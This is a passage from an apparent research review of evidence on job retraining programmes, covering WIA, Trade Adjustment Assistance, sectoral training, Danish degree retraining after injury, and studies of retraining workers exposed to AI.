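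Advocates on both sides have drawn stronger conclusions from the trial than it can support. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wrote that the 15-month results continued "a decades-long trend of ineffective employment and training programs", although many participants were still in courses at that point. Wilson (2019), writing for a group that campaigns for skills training, objected in *Understanding the New Evaluation of WIA* that the trial tested permission to offer training rather than training itself. Only 27% of people with access to WIA training money earned a vocational credential, compared with 22% of those without access.

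Wilson is right that the trial cannot settle whether vocational training works, but it offers evidence on the narrower question of what happens when a government adds this kind of funding to a system where people can already find courses elsewhere. Much of the money went to people who would have trained anyway, which reduced their costs without necessarily raising their earnings.

Scarce funding weakened the test further. In 2012 the programme had its lowest budget in more than a decade, and many areas ran out of training money during the trial. According to a technical supplement from the Department of Labor, the evaluators assigned more people to the restricted groups while an area had no training funds, because the full offer then meant little. This limited the problem, but a better-funded programme might have produced a larger difference in enrolment, and perhaps better courses.

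It is less clear that high unemployment hid a benefit of training. The national unemployment rate averaged about 8% in 2012, so even well-trained people may have struggled to find work. But people lose less pay by taking a course when jobs are scarce. The evaluators found weak evidence that training had similar effects in areas with high and low unemployment.

### What staff help achieved

The trial's results were more encouraging for staff help without funded training. Over 30 months, people who could get this help reported earning about $7,100 (20%) more than people limited to basic services. The wage reports show a gain of $3,300 (7%) over 36 months.

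That is a large effect for the amount of help these people received. On average they had only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than the basic-services group, though they were also more likely to attend workshops and take skills assessments. Counsellors may have steered people towards better choices. People with staff help were less likely to work in retail, which pays poorly, and those of them who trained were more likely to earn a credential.

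The $7,100 estimate may be too high. The wage reports show a gain less than half as large, almost none of it after the second year, whereas in the survey people with staff help were still earning over $900 a quarter more at the end. The full-offer group could get the same staff help, but it earned only about $3,400 more in total than the basic-services group in the survey and $1,800 more in the wage reports. Neither difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

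Both results depend on comparisons with the people who had staff help but no training offer. If that group happened to include some unusually lucky job seekers, staff help would look better than it is and the training offer would look worse. The 7% gain is probably the safer figure. It is still a good return, since the evaluators calculated from the wage reports that the benefits to society exceeded the costs by about $3,000 per person.

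*Back to Work* (Bloom, 1990) reports results in the same direction from an older randomised trial of 2,192 displaced workers at three sites in Texas, who applied for a mix of job-search help and limited training in 1984 and 1985. Women who took part earned $1,148 (34%) more over the following year, and their weekly pay was still 19% higher at the end of the year. Men gained $673 (8%), nearly all of it soon after they joined. Two of the sites spent roughly $700 to $1,100 per participant. The third ran a more elaborate programme costing about $3,000 or more per participant, but men there gained no more than men at the cheaper sites. The trial did not randomly assign workers to sites, so local conditions may explain part of this result.

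### Results for displaced workers

Many people in the WIA trial faced a different problem from the long-serving workers in studies of mass layoffs. About a quarter of participants had not had a job in the previous five years, and 77% had no education beyond high school. WIA served displaced workers through a separate stream, which also included some people who had been self-employed or had run a household. It served everyone else through its "adult" stream.

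The training offer raised enrolment among displaced workers from 43% to 54%. In the survey, displaced workers with the full offer earned about $8,200 less over 30 months than those with staff help alone, while the difference in the adult stream was under $400. If the extra enrolment explained the whole $8,200 gap, each additional displaced worker who trained would have lost about $75,000, far more than most participants could have earned in that time. By the end of the third year, wage reports showed displaced workers with the full offer earning $526 more a quarter, but this difference could also be due to chance. The results are too noisy to show whether the offer helped or hurt displaced workers.

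The results for staff help also conflicted. Displaced workers who could get it reported earning about $9,100 more over 30 months than those who could get only basic services. In the wage reports, however, they were earning about $400 less per quarter than the basic-services group at the end of the third year, a difference that could be due to chance. Staff help probably got displaced workers into jobs sooner, but there is little sign that it closed a lasting pay gap.

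Larger studies without a lottery can help where the trial is imprecise. In *Does Federally-Funded Job Training Work?*, Andersson, Holzer and colleagues followed more than 76,000 people who registered for WIA in two unnamed states between 1999 and 2005. They compared those who received training with similar registrants who received only other WIA services. This comparison concerns taking a course, not just being offered one, so it is closer to what a worker deciding whether to enrol wants to know.

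Andersson and colleagues adjusted for three years of previous earnings, age, education and other characteristics to allow for the usual differences between people who enrol and people who don't. Trainees and non-trainees in the same stream had fairly similar earnings before they registered, and those earnings fell in similar ways as they got into difficulty. A difference-in-differences comparison gave much the same results. These checks don't rule out a hidden difference in motivation, but such a difference would tend to make training look more effective than it was.

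Even so, they found moderate gains for people in the adult stream but not for displaced workers. Mathematica Policy Research summarises figures from an earlier version of their paper, along with a study of 12 states by Heinrich and colleagues (2008). The table gives the estimated effect of training on displaced workers' quarterly earnings:

| Displaced workers | Quarter 1 | Quarter 5 | Quarter 10 | Quarter 16 |
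|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich and colleagues, women | −$629 | −$883 | −$39 | −$2 |
| Heinrich and colleagues, men | −$447 | −$574 | −$49 | −$164 |
| Andersson and colleagues, state A | −$939 | −$478 | −$155 | – |
| Andersson and colleagues, state B | −$1,258 | −$662 | +$163 | – |

Only state B shows a gain by the tenth quarter. At $163 a quarter, that gain would take about three years to offset the losses from the first and fifth quarters alone, and there were also losses in the quarters between.

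Displaced workers probably gained less because they had been earning more before they lost their jobs. In both states that Andersson and colleagues studied, they had earned substantially more before registering than people in the adult stream. A short course in nursing assistance can raise the pay of someone who has only had casual work, but it is much less likely to restore the salary of a laid-off accountant, who also gives up more earnings by spending months in class. Many people who lose jobs to AI may be in the accountant's position, so the results for displaced workers are a better guide to their prospects than the programme's overall average.

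### Why earnings fall before they rise

The early losses in the table are normal. People in class have less time to work or look for a job, while those who skipped the course are already earning and gaining experience. Economists call this the lock-in effect. It makes almost any course look harmful at first, and it lasts longer for longer courses.

Suppose a worker could take a job at $40,000 a year today. A three-month course would cost $10,000 in lost pay and raise earnings by 5% afterwards. A two-year course would cost $80,000 and raise them by 20%. The table shows how much better or worse off the worker would be than if they had taken the job straight away. It ignores fees and assumes no paid work during the course.

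| Time since starting | Three-month course, pay up 5% | Two-year course, pay up 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | −$5,500 | −$76,000 |
| 10 years | +$9,500 | −$16,000 |
| 20 years | +$29,500 | +$64,000 |

The two-year course would look like a large loss in an evaluation that stopped after 30 months, but it breaks even after 12 years and eventually earns the worker more than twice as much as the short course. A 30-year-old has time to benefit, but a 55-year-old might retire before breaking even. Discounting future pay at 5% a year also cuts the long course's 20-year gain to about $10,000, less than the short course's $15,000. The long course looks much better for someone who can work while studying or who would otherwise have been unemployed.

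This only partly explains the WIA results. The typical trainee who finished a course did so about eight months after joining the trial, and the wage reports continued for more than two years after that. Any benefit from a short course should have begun to show within that time, even if it had not yet made up for the earlier losses.

*What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2018) combined the results of more than 200 studies of programmes for unemployed people in many countries and found a similar time pattern. On average, the programmes had almost no effect in the short run but more positive effects two to three years after people finished. Programmes that built skills showed the larger later gains, while help with job search tended to work quickly or not at all. Effects were also larger for women and people who had been out of work for a long time, and results were better in recessions.

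That gives some reason for optimism about retraining people in a slump, including one caused by AI. But much of the review covers whether people had a job, and a course can get someone back to work without closing the pay gap. The programmes also varied widely, so the average effect could be positive even if the short courses that WIA mostly funded had poor results.

### The dispute over Trade Adjustment Assistance

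Trade Adjustment Assistance, whose participants were excluded from the WIA trial, is a closer parallel to technological displacement. The programme served workers who had lost their jobs because of imports, many of whom could not expect their old industry to recover. It could pay for longer training than WIA usually did, and it extended unemployment payments while workers trained.

The two best-known evaluations of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) reached different conclusions about whether it worked. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program Under the 2002 Amendments* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) matched participants to similar people claiming ordinary unemployment benefits. Participants earned much less than their matches during the first two years, when many were in training, and still earned about $3,300 less in the fourth year.

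*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman, 2018) uses a quasi-experiment. Government investigators decided whether each group of laid-off workers qualified for the programme, and some approved more cases than others. Because cases were assigned to investigators almost at random, Hyman could compare workers who got a lenient investigator with workers who got a strict one. Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in pay at first, but after ten years they had earned roughly $50,000 more in total.

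The longer follow-up explains some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Hyman also found that the yearly gain had disappeared by the tenth year. Most of the $50,000 must therefore have come before then, so the two studies' estimates may well differ even for the fourth year.

The comparison groups are the more likely explanation. A machinist who lost a job to imports and a machinist laid off for another reason can look identical in the data, but the second has a better chance of returning to the same kind of work. Schochet and colleagues may therefore have attributed some of the harm caused by imports to the programme. Hyman's comparison avoids this problem because everyone in it had applied for the same help, so it deserves more weight. But it is a single study, and it mainly shows what happened in borderline cases, where the decision depended on the investigator.

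Hyman's workers also received income support, so the $50,000 is the combined effect of training and that support, though he argues that training accounts for the lasting gains. The programme may have achieved this despite poor incentives. *Policies to Reduce High-Tenured Displaced Workers’ Earnings Losses Through Retraining* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2011) criticises it for encouraging some people to take low-value courses to keep their benefits, and for penalising others who accepted a job while taking a good course.

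Because the earnings gain fades, a two-year course taken in response to AI has to pay for itself before its skills go out of date. Workers who lost jobs to imports had about ten years to recoup the cost. If AI changes the new occupation sooner than that, even a well-chosen course may not pay for itself.

### What community college courses added

The same three economists had earlier examined what displaced workers gained from community colleges, the two-year public colleges where much American retraining takes place. In *Estimating the Returns to Community College Schooling for Displaced Workers* (2005), they linked the college transcripts of people who lost jobs in Washington State in the early 1990s to their earnings records. They accounted for the temporary fall in earnings just after people leave college, which would make the courses look less beneficial in a simple before-and-after comparison.

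An academic year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 9% for men and 13% for women. A year of technical vocational courses, or of academic maths and science, raised earnings by about 14% for men and 29% for women. Less technical courses raised earnings very little, if at all.

Workers chose their own courses. The researchers could adjust for fixed differences between workers, but someone who chose electronics may, for other reasons, have had better prospects that year than someone who chose a general course. The estimated returns to technical subjects could therefore be somewhat too high. Still, the gap between subjects is large, and it offers one explanation for the disappointing results elsewhere, because an average over all courses includes many that don't raise earnings.

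Even retraining with good returns may not make up for a large loss of earnings. In their 2011 proposal, Jacobson and colleagues estimate that a displaced worker needs the equivalent of two academic years of retraining to recover from a 20% fall in earnings. WIA's vouchers provided about a tenth of what long-serving displaced workers would need. On those figures, the programme was unlikely to restore many of their old salaries.

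They also think intensive retraining suits only some displaced workers, mainly those with the academic preparation to finish a demanding course. Many older workers would have too few working years left to benefit, and few families can cover tuition and living costs after losing a main income. In 2011, displaced workers often couldn't get federal Pell grants, the usual aid for low-income students, because they already had a four-year degree or earned too much in a new job.

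That last obstacle could matter more with AI, since many exposed workers have degrees. The community college results may not carry over to these workers. Factory workers who took a year of technical courses in the 1990s were often learning technical skills for the first time, and employers then wanted more workers who had them. A laid-off programmer already has a technical education, so another year could add much less.

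## What kinds of retraining have worked, and for whom?

Two kinds of retraining have raised pay far more than the short courses WIA mostly funded. In the United States, training built around a single industry has raised low-wage workers' earnings by 12 to 34%. In Denmark, manual workers who took a degree after a serious injury later earned 25% more than they had before the injury. Neither result shows that a laid-off accountant could do as well, because the American trainees mostly started on low pay and the Danish workers moved into the kind of desk work that AI can increasingly do.

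### Training for one industry

Sectoral training prepares people for jobs in an industry that pays well and is hiring locally. Programme staff ask employers which workers they are short of, then teach the skills for those jobs. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised trials of such programmes, with 6,465 participants including the control groups.

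The programmes share most of their features. Staff first screen applicants for motivation and basic skills. In WorkAdvance, which four organisations ran in New York, Tulsa and north-east Ohio, the minimum standard in reading and maths ranged from sixth-grade level (about age 12) to a high-school diploma. People who pass take a course leading to a certificate that employers in the industry recognise, and get coaching in interviews and workplace skills. Staff then help them find a job, and afterwards stay in touch with them and their employers. Some programmes also offer a weekly stipend or help with childcare and transport, according to *Sectoral employment programs as a path to quality jobs*, a summary of the same trials by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised evaluation.

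| Trial | Main industries | Length of training | Earnings gain in year 2 | Gain in the latest year reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | IT, health care, manufacturing, construction | About 2 to 20 weeks | 29% | – |
| WorkAdvance | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% (year 6 to 7) |
| Year Up | IT, finance | One year, half of it an internship | 39% | 34% (year 5) |
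| Project QUEST | Health care | One to three years | Small loss | 15% (year 11) |

These figures compare everyone who won a place in the lottery with everyone who lost. Both groups had already passed the screening, so the screening cannot explain the gains. The results may not apply to people whom the staff turned away, because the trials did not include them.

Project QUEST, in San Antonio, supports people through full-time courses at community colleges. Most of its participants were still studying in the second year, which explains the early loss. Their earnings gain peaked at 21% in the sixth year, then shrank slowly. Arnold Ventures' *Long-term (9- and 11-year) earnings impacts in the Project QUEST randomized trial* reports an eleventh-year gain of $4,616, though that estimate is less statistically certain than the earlier ones.

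Newer results for Year Up, which takes 18-to-24-year-olds, are also good. In the seventh year, it was still raising average earnings by 30%, or $8,251, according to Social Programs That Work's *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers*, part of an online guide to trial results. Year Up is expensive, at a net cost of about $23,000 per participant, but Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that it had produced about $38,000 in benefits within five years.

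### Why these programmes raised pay

The gains came mainly from better jobs rather than higher employment. Year Up raised employment by 3 to 5 percentage points in the second year. That effect had disappeared by the third year, but participants were still earning 41% more than the control group. Eighteen months after the lottery, 46% of participants had a job paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 15% of the control group. At Per Scholas, a New York organisation that trains people for IT jobs, J-PAL reports that 61% of WorkAdvance participants were working in IT in the second year, compared with 20% of the control group.

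Katz and colleagues consider several reasons why a few months of training could do this. One is that employers train too few people in skills that are useful elsewhere. A hospital that pays to train a technician may lose her to another hospital, so it trains fewer people than the industry needs, and workers on low pay can rarely afford the course themselves. A programme that pays for the course can train people who would otherwise go without it.

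The staff may also have been quick to spot shortages, but that probably doesn't explain all of the gains. Gains from spotting shortages early should fade as other people train for the same jobs, and these lasted for five to eleven years.

The benefit could also come from the personal help, with the course adding little. A trusted organisation can vouch for people without a degree or the right contacts, whom many employers would not normally consider. WorkAdvance offers a rough test, because two of its providers began by placing many people in jobs straight away and later moved towards training them first. Their results were stronger for people who enrolled later, which suggests the training matters. However, both providers were new to this kind of programme, so their staff may also have been improving.

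The WorkAdvance offer also raised enrolment more than the WIA offer did, adding 21 to 27 trainees per hundred people instead of nine. Even so, extra enrolment cannot explain the whole 14% average gain in earnings. If it did, each extra trainee would have earned more than 50% more, which is hard to believe of courses lasting a few weeks or months. WorkAdvance must also have helped people who would have trained anyway, probably by giving them a better course and introducing them to employers.

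### Why success has been hard to copy

The four WorkAdvance providers followed the same model but had widely varying results. Per Scholas had run sectoral training for years and had close ties to employers. Its participants earned 26% more than the control group in the second year and about $28,700 more over five years, at a net cost of about $4,500 per participant. St. Nick's Alliance, which trained people for environmental clean-up work, cost more and had little effect on earnings in the second year.

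Experience does not fully explain the differences. By the sixth year, 41% of the St. Nick's group were earning at least $30,000, compared with 32% of its control group, a bigger difference than at Per Scholas. Towards Employment, the provider in Ohio, had done better early on, but J-PAL reports no statistically significant effect on earnings there by the sixth year. Each provider's trial had only a few hundred participants, so chance probably explains some of the change in their ranking. The average across all four is more reliable than any one provider's result.

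Project QUEST has a strong long-term record, but only in one city and one industry, and Social Programs That Work recommends a replication elsewhere. The programme cost $16,244 per participant and returned 234% on that spending, according to a recent follow-up covered by the San Antonio Report. Mark Elliott, who worked on the evaluation, told the Report that only five or six US organisations had ever shown significant earnings gains in a rigorous study of this kind. Year Up provides the best evidence that such a programme can work in many places, because its trial covered eight cities.

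A government could buy more sectoral training places fairly quickly. Employers' trust takes longer to build, and each area has a limited number of good vacancies and of applicants who can pass the screening. Congress made sectoral strategies part of WIOA in 2014, but a public job centre that adopts them will not necessarily get Per Scholas's results.

It is even less clear that these programmes would help professionals. Most participants had low incomes, no college degree and no job when they applied. In the second year, only about a fifth of the WorkAdvance control group had a job paying over $15 an hour. Much of the benefit came from getting people into well-paid industries that had been closed to them, and a laid-off insurance analyst who earned $80,000 has already worked in one.

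### How Danish education rules created a comparison

*Changing Tracks* (Humlum, Munch and Plato, 2025) provides evidence on much longer retraining for people with years of work behind them. It uses Danish records to study people whose accidents at work had permanently reduced their ability to earn. The typical subject was a man in his early forties with a vocational qualification and a physically demanding job. On average, injured workers lost about 40% of their earnings and recovered very little of that loss over the next ten years.

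Danish admission rules allow a fairer comparison than one between workers who chose to study and those who didn't, since that choice depends on health and ambition. A qualified carpenter can go straight into a bachelor's programme in construction architecture, while a blacksmith must first complete three years of high school. According to the study's appendix, 24% of injured carpenters retrained and no blacksmiths did. Most people choose a trade in their teens, so they are unlikely to have picked carpentry for the retraining it would allow after an injury.

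The method has three steps:

- Match each injured worker to an uninjured one of the same age, sex, education and occupation, to see what the accident cost.
- Compare that cost between workers whose trades gave access to a degree and similar workers whose trades did not.
- Divide the difference by the share of workers who retrained because they had access, to get the effect on the people who actually studied.

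This comparison relies on the carpenters and blacksmiths being alike in other ways. Humlum and colleagues found that the two groups had similar school grades at 16 and similar parents. The groups also fared alike after minor accidents, which did not lead anyone to retrain. If the carpenters were more resilient, they should have done better after those accidents too.

Workers who retrained because they had access to a degree returned to full-time work and earned 25% more than before their injury. Without retraining, they would have ended up on disability benefits. Access led only about one in ten workers to enroll, much like the WIA offer, but the effect is easy to detect because each of them gained so much. Through the workers' higher tax payments and lower benefits, the Danish government recovered about four times what it spent on tuition and income support.

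### What the injured workers studied, and who enrolled

Most of those who retrained took bachelor's programmes lasting three to four years. More than 80% finished, about the same rate as ordinary Danish students, so mid-career manual workers can cope with a degree if they choose to take one. Almost nobody took short courses. Humlum said in Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Pay Coal Miners to Go to College?* (2025) that six-week coding courses were available but no injured workers took them.

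The degrees usually built on what people already knew. About 66% of the studying was in the same broad field as the worker's old job, compared with 6% if people had chosen at random. For example, a carpenter who becomes a construction architect no longer has to do the lifting but can still use years of knowledge about how buildings go together.

Money was less of an obstacle than in most countries. Tuition was free, and an injured worker could receive 19,000 kroner ($2,700) a month while studying, the same as the disability benefit. The ordinary student grant was about a third of that.

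Even on these terms, most people did not enrol. In an earlier draft of *Changing Tracks*, Humlum, Munch and Plato (2023) found that only about 13% of injured workers with direct access to a degree had enrolled in one, at any level, within ten years. Enrolment fell sharply with age. Almost half of those injured between the ages of 20 and 25 went into higher education. *Rebuilding careers* (American Economic Association, 2025), which covers the published version, gives rates of roughly 30% for people in their twenties and thirties and 7% for people in their forties. Almost nobody over 50 enrolled.

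This makes sense for workers close to retirement but is harder to explain for people in their forties. Humlum and colleagues estimate that retraining would pay off for about a third of them, several times the share who enrol. In the 2023 draft, they calculated that a middle-aged worker on the margin of enrolling gave up $75,000 by not enrolling. Some people may live too far from a college or lack the money. Others may doubt that they can still study, though we can't tell from enrolment figures whether they are right.

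That estimate also suggests that if enrolment expanded, the additional students would benefit less on average than current ones, because the people who already enrol tend to be those with the most to gain.

### Effects on mental health

Retraining also seems to have protected workers' mental health. In *Reskilling and Resilience*, Humlum and Plato (2025) studied injured craftsmen and found that 10 to 15% of them started taking antidepressants because of the accident, though all the injuries were physical. The rate was lower among those with access to a degree. Humlum and Plato calculate that retraining prevented one case of depression for every two to three people who retrained. The benefit was greatest while the men were still studying and had largely faded by the time they settled into new jobs. Because it was greatest before their pay rose, having something to work towards may have helped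 them more than the money.

The men's partners benefited as much as the men did, and for longer. About 7% of partners began taking antidepressants when the man had no access to retraining, compared with about 2% when he did. Partners of men without access were also more likely to stop working. When the men could retrain, separations rose by about 3 percentage points. Humlum and Plato think retraining let some women leave relationships they would otherwise have felt bound to stay in. They value the mental-health and partner benefits at $224,000 per retrained worker, with three-quarters of that coming from the partners' better health and employment.

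The estimate of cases prevented is less certain than the general finding, because it assumes that the whole difference between the groups came from the 11% of men who enrolled. If so, at least a third of those men would have been taking antidepressants had they not enrolled. That is possible, since they would have been living on disability benefits. But if the option of a degree also gave hope to men who never enrolled, the effect of studying was smaller than estimated.

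### Is a physical injury a fair model for AI?

A carpenter with a ruined back and a translator whose clients now use AI have both lost the use of skills that took years to learn, and neither can expect to recover by waiting for the economy to improve. Humlum makes a similar comparison with factory workers who lose their jobs to robots or imports. In all these cases, the old work pays less than it did, and the worker needs a way into different work.

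The main difference with AI is the direction of the move. Injuries took away the Danish workers' physical abilities but not their mental ones, at a time when employers paid well for mental work. They retrained for jobs that Humlum describes as mostly sitting at a computer making calculations. AI lowers the value of some of that work, so an office worker's most closely related degree may lead to another occupation exposed to AI. The study shows that people can move from physical to mental work, but it provides no evidence on the reverse.

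Humlum and colleagues found that the few workers who suffered permanent brain injuries did not retrain. This is a poor guide to how workers will respond to AI, because a brain injury makes it harder both to work and to study, while a translator displaced by AI can still learn as well as before.

An injury also leaves the worker's industry unchanged. After one carpenter fell off a roof, builders still needed construction architects and still valued the carpenter's experience. If AI shrinks the work of a whole profession, it may also reduce demand in the related jobs where that experience would be useful.

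Finally, the large returns to retraining depend on how badly workers would have done without it. Ten years after losing their jobs in mass layoffs, Danish workers earned only about 4% less than matched workers, and far fewer of them went back to college. Humlum and colleagues conclude that retraining mainly pays after long-term displacement from manual jobs. They estimate that workers suited to retraining account for about 16% of what mass layoffs cost the Danish public budget.

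Suppose a worker who used to earn $50,000 could take a four-year degree and then earn $62,500, the Danish gain of 25%. If the alternative is a lifetime on disability benefits, and the state pays students the same amount, the worker loses no income by studying. If the alternative is a new job at $42,500, the worker gives up $170,000 in pay while studying and needs eight and a half years after graduation to make it back. A grant of $30,000 a year would cut that to two and a half years, but it would cost taxpayers $120,000, with no savings on disability benefits to offset it. Many people displaced by AI will probably be able to find some kind of work, so their situation is closer to the second case.

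### What successful retraining has had in common

The American and Danish programmes both invested heavily in each person, though the American training lasted weeks or months for most people and the Danish training lasted years. Year Up spent over $20,000 per participant, and Denmark paid people to study for up to four years. Both are far more than a WIA voucher would cover.

Both also started from what people could already do. The Danish workers chose degrees close to their old trades. Sectoral programmes screened applicants and admitted those whose reading, maths and motivation were good enough for the course, whether or not they had worked in the industry.

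In both cases, the training also led to a particular job that employers were filling. This may be the hardest condition to meet while AI is changing jobs. A carpenter who starts a four-year degree in 2027 won't be looking for work as a construction architect until 2031, and nobody can be sure what that job will involve then. Shorter courses are easier to redirect. Per Scholas taught computer repair in the early 2000s and had moved on to a wider range of IT skills a decade later, and its trainees earned substantially more both times.

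## Can retraining move workers into jobs that AI will not soon change?

WIOA training has probably helped some people leave jobs exposed to AI for better-paid work that is less exposed. But only about one in twenty WIOA participants gets training, and the most favorable estimates of its value cover less than a year after training ends. It is too early to know whether the new jobs will stay less exposed to AI long enough to repay the cost of training.

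### Working with AI or moving away from it

Suppose an insurer starts using AI to read claims and lays off a claims clerk. She could learn to use the new tools and look for a job checking their output, where her knowledge of insurance would still be useful. Or she could train for work that AI affects less, such as nursing, and start again in a junior position.

Both choices have risks. If the tools improve, insurers may need fewer people to check them, and she could lose a second job for the same reason as the first. If she becomes a nurse, she gives up pay while she studies, and most of what she knows about claims won't help her on a ward. She can't choose on exposure scores alone, because they don't forecast job loss.

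### Comparing trainees with similar job seekers

In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues estimated what American workers gained by training for jobs more and less exposed to AI. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York published the paper in August 2025, and the economists have since revised it.

The August version draws on records of 1.67 million periods of training under WIA and WIOA between 2012 and 2023. Complete records give the trainee's old occupation, the one they were training for and the one they ended up in. They also give the trainee's pay for three quarters before joining the programme and three quarters after leaving it. The comparison works like this:

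- Give each occupation an exposure score. Hyman and colleagues mainly used a score published in 2018, for which people rated how well machine learning could do an occupation's tasks.
- Split the trainees into those whose old occupation scored above the median and those whose old occupation scored below it.
- Match each trainee to someone who got job-search assistance but no training. Both must have left their programme in the same year, and their old jobs must belong to the same broad occupational group and the same fifth of occupations by exposure. They should also be as alike as possible in age, sex, race, education and location.
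- Subtract the match's quarterly pay from the trainee's, and average the differences.

Trainees from jobs highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than the workers they were matched with (roughly 14%). Their gain was about 25% smaller than that of trainees from less exposed jobs. Trainees aiming for a highly exposed occupation gained only about $1,040. Hyman and colleagues conclude that workers from exposed jobs adapt mainly by avoiding AI, and that deepening their AI skills pays less.

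That conclusion depends on an unusual meaning of AI skills. Hyman and colleagues call the highly exposed target jobs "AI-intensive" because machine learning could do more of their tasks than in the typical occupation, whether or not workers use AI tools. The most exposed fifth of occupations includes customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks, so someone who trained as an office clerk in 2016 would count as having chosen AI-intensive work. The $1,040 figure is weak evidence about courses in using generative AI, which did not exist for most of the period.

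Exposure scores also varied little between occupations. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 3.47 and the standard deviation was only 0.10, so many jobs just above the median, the line between high and low exposure, are barely more exposed than jobs just below it. Hyman and colleagues found a similar pattern when they drew the line elsewhere. But trainees chose their own target occupations, so those who aimed for clerical work may have had weaker prospects than those who aimed for nursing.

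### The revised estimates

In a later version with data through 2024, Hyman and colleagues report that the gain for workers from exposed jobs rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. Another revision gives figures of $900 and $2,900. They attribute the increase mainly to moves into less exposed occupations, and to a lesser extent to more courses teaching skills that complement AI.

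In August 2025 they had offered a different explanation. Gains were largest in the most recent years, when employers were desperate for staff, and a new certificate may have been enough for firms to hire people they would normally have turned down. The distinction matters because if training helped only when workers were scarce, it would help less in a slump, when more people need it.

The revised figures somewhat weaken the staff-shortage explanation, because a general shortage should have raised all trainees' gains, and workers from less exposed jobs had large gains throughout. But the shortages may have been worst in the less exposed jobs people were moving into. If so, both explanations are partly right, and an office worker who retrains when hospitals and trucking firms have enough staff should expect to gain less than $3,000 a quarter.

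The increase can't be mainly a response to generative AI either. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so nearly everyone who finished a course in 2022 had chosen it before then. These workers moved away from exposed jobs for other reasons, perhaps because nursing paid better than answering phones.

### What the AI Retrainability Index measures

Hyman and colleagues also ranked occupations by how well their workers moved into more exposed jobs. Their AI Retrainability Index looks at each route from an old occupation to a new one and multiplies two numbers. One is the change in the trainee's exposure score, minus the change in the match's score. The other is the trainee's pay gain over the match, rescaled so that the worst result on any route becomes 0 and the best becomes 1:

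rescaled gain = (gain − lowest gain) ÷ (highest gain − lowest gain)

An occupation's index combines the results for all the routes out of it. Suppose pay gains range from −20% to +60%, and consider three invented routes out of office work:

| New job | Extra change in exposure | Pay gain | Rescaled gain | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegal | +1 | +20% | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| Telephone sales | +1 | −10% | 0.125 | +0.125 |
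| Nurse | −1 | +60% | 1 | −1 |

The nurse has the biggest pay rise and the job least exposed to AI, but the lowest score. The telephone seller takes a pay cut and still scores above zero. So the index is useful for finding occupations whose workers can move up into more exposed work, but it is a poor guide for someone who wants to get away from AI.

Only three broad occupational groups had a positive index. Legal workers, most of them paralegals, ranked highest, with computing and arts and media workers also near the top. People in these fields already use AI heavily, so moving further into exposed work means betting that employers will still need people to work with AI.

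By a simpler test, Hyman and colleagues count 25 to 40% of occupations as "AI-retrainable", meaning that on average people who left them ended up with higher pay in more exposed jobs. Among individual trainees, 26 to 34% achieved both, but luck alone could produce a similar figure. If trainees are equally likely to be ahead of or behind their match on pay, and likewise on exposure, and the two outcomes are independent, a quarter of trainees will be ahead on both.

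### How far to trust the pay gains

The August 2025 estimates include only people who had some pay in all six quarters observed. This excludes anyone who spent six months jobless before enrolling and anyone who stayed jobless after the course. The estimates therefore measure how much more trainees earned once they had work, and a course that left many people unemployed could still appear successful. Hyman and colleagues found nearly identical gains when they relaxed the rule, which reduces this concern.

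Missing occupation codes are harder to deal with. Local workforce boards decide whether to report them, and only 22% of training periods have a full set of codes. After dropping other incomplete records, Hyman and colleagues were left with 108,215 periods, about 6% of the total. Workers in states that report the codes are similar to workers in states that don't, but offices that track which jobs their trainees get may also be better at helping them find work.

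Matching also does not remove the problem of who gets into training. A caseworker must approve each trainee and may favour people who seem organised or keen, traits that are not in the records. Hyman and colleagues argue that caseworkers' decisions introduce an element of chance. Trainees and their matches also had similar pay before the programme, even though the economists did not match them on past pay. But the records do not identify the caseworker, so the economists could not compare lenient and strict ones, as Hyman had done with Trade Adjustment Assistance investigators. In the WIA trial, where a lottery decided who was offered training, the offer had no detectable effect on earnings.

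The $1,470 gain also doesn't subtract the costs of retraining, because Hyman and colleagues start counting when people leave the programme. If a six-month course keeps someone out of a $40,000-a-year job, they lose $20,000 in pay. At $1,470 a quarter, they would need almost three and a half years after the course to recover that money. At $3,000 a quarter they would need less than two years, and at $1,040 nearly five. The records follow people for nine months, so they can't show whether the gain lasted long enough to make up the lost pay in any of these cases.

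### A less hopeful view of WIOA

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) examined 23 million completed periods of participation in WIOA services, mostly between 2017 and 2023. Where the records showed people's jobs before and after, 27% returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Jacobs and Canedy conclude that WIOA gives vulnerable people a second chance at steady work but rarely moves them into jobs that are harder to automate.

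The researchers built their own Retrainability Index, which runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no change. Half of the score reflects the change in a person's pay, and the other half reflects whether the new job involves fewer routine mental and manual tasks, since earlier waves of automation mostly replaced routine tasks. The median score was 0.01. People who scored well usually did so because their pay had risen.

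Jacobs and Canedy disagree with Hyman and colleagues largely because the two papers cover different people. Hyman and colleagues estimated the effect of training on people who trained, while Jacobs and Canedy studied all participants, only about 5% of whom had any training. Most of the rest got job matching or career advice, which is meant to get people back to work quickly. If the claims clerk gets help with her CV, she will probably find another office job.

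Over 75% of the trainees Jacobs and Canedy studied earned more in real terms after training. About 39% moved to jobs with less routine mental work and 29% to jobs with less routine manual work, compared with 22% of people who did not train. Jacobs and Canedy call the improvement slight, but 39% is nearly twice 22%.

Jacobs and Canedy are also wary of crediting the pay rises to training. Trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants before they joined. Many had probably enrolled at a low point, and their pay would have recovered somewhat without a course. Hyman and colleagues' matching is designed to deal with this problem. Jacobs and Canedy tried a similar method and found some evidence of benefits from registered apprenticeships, but decided that matching could not account for differences such as motivation.

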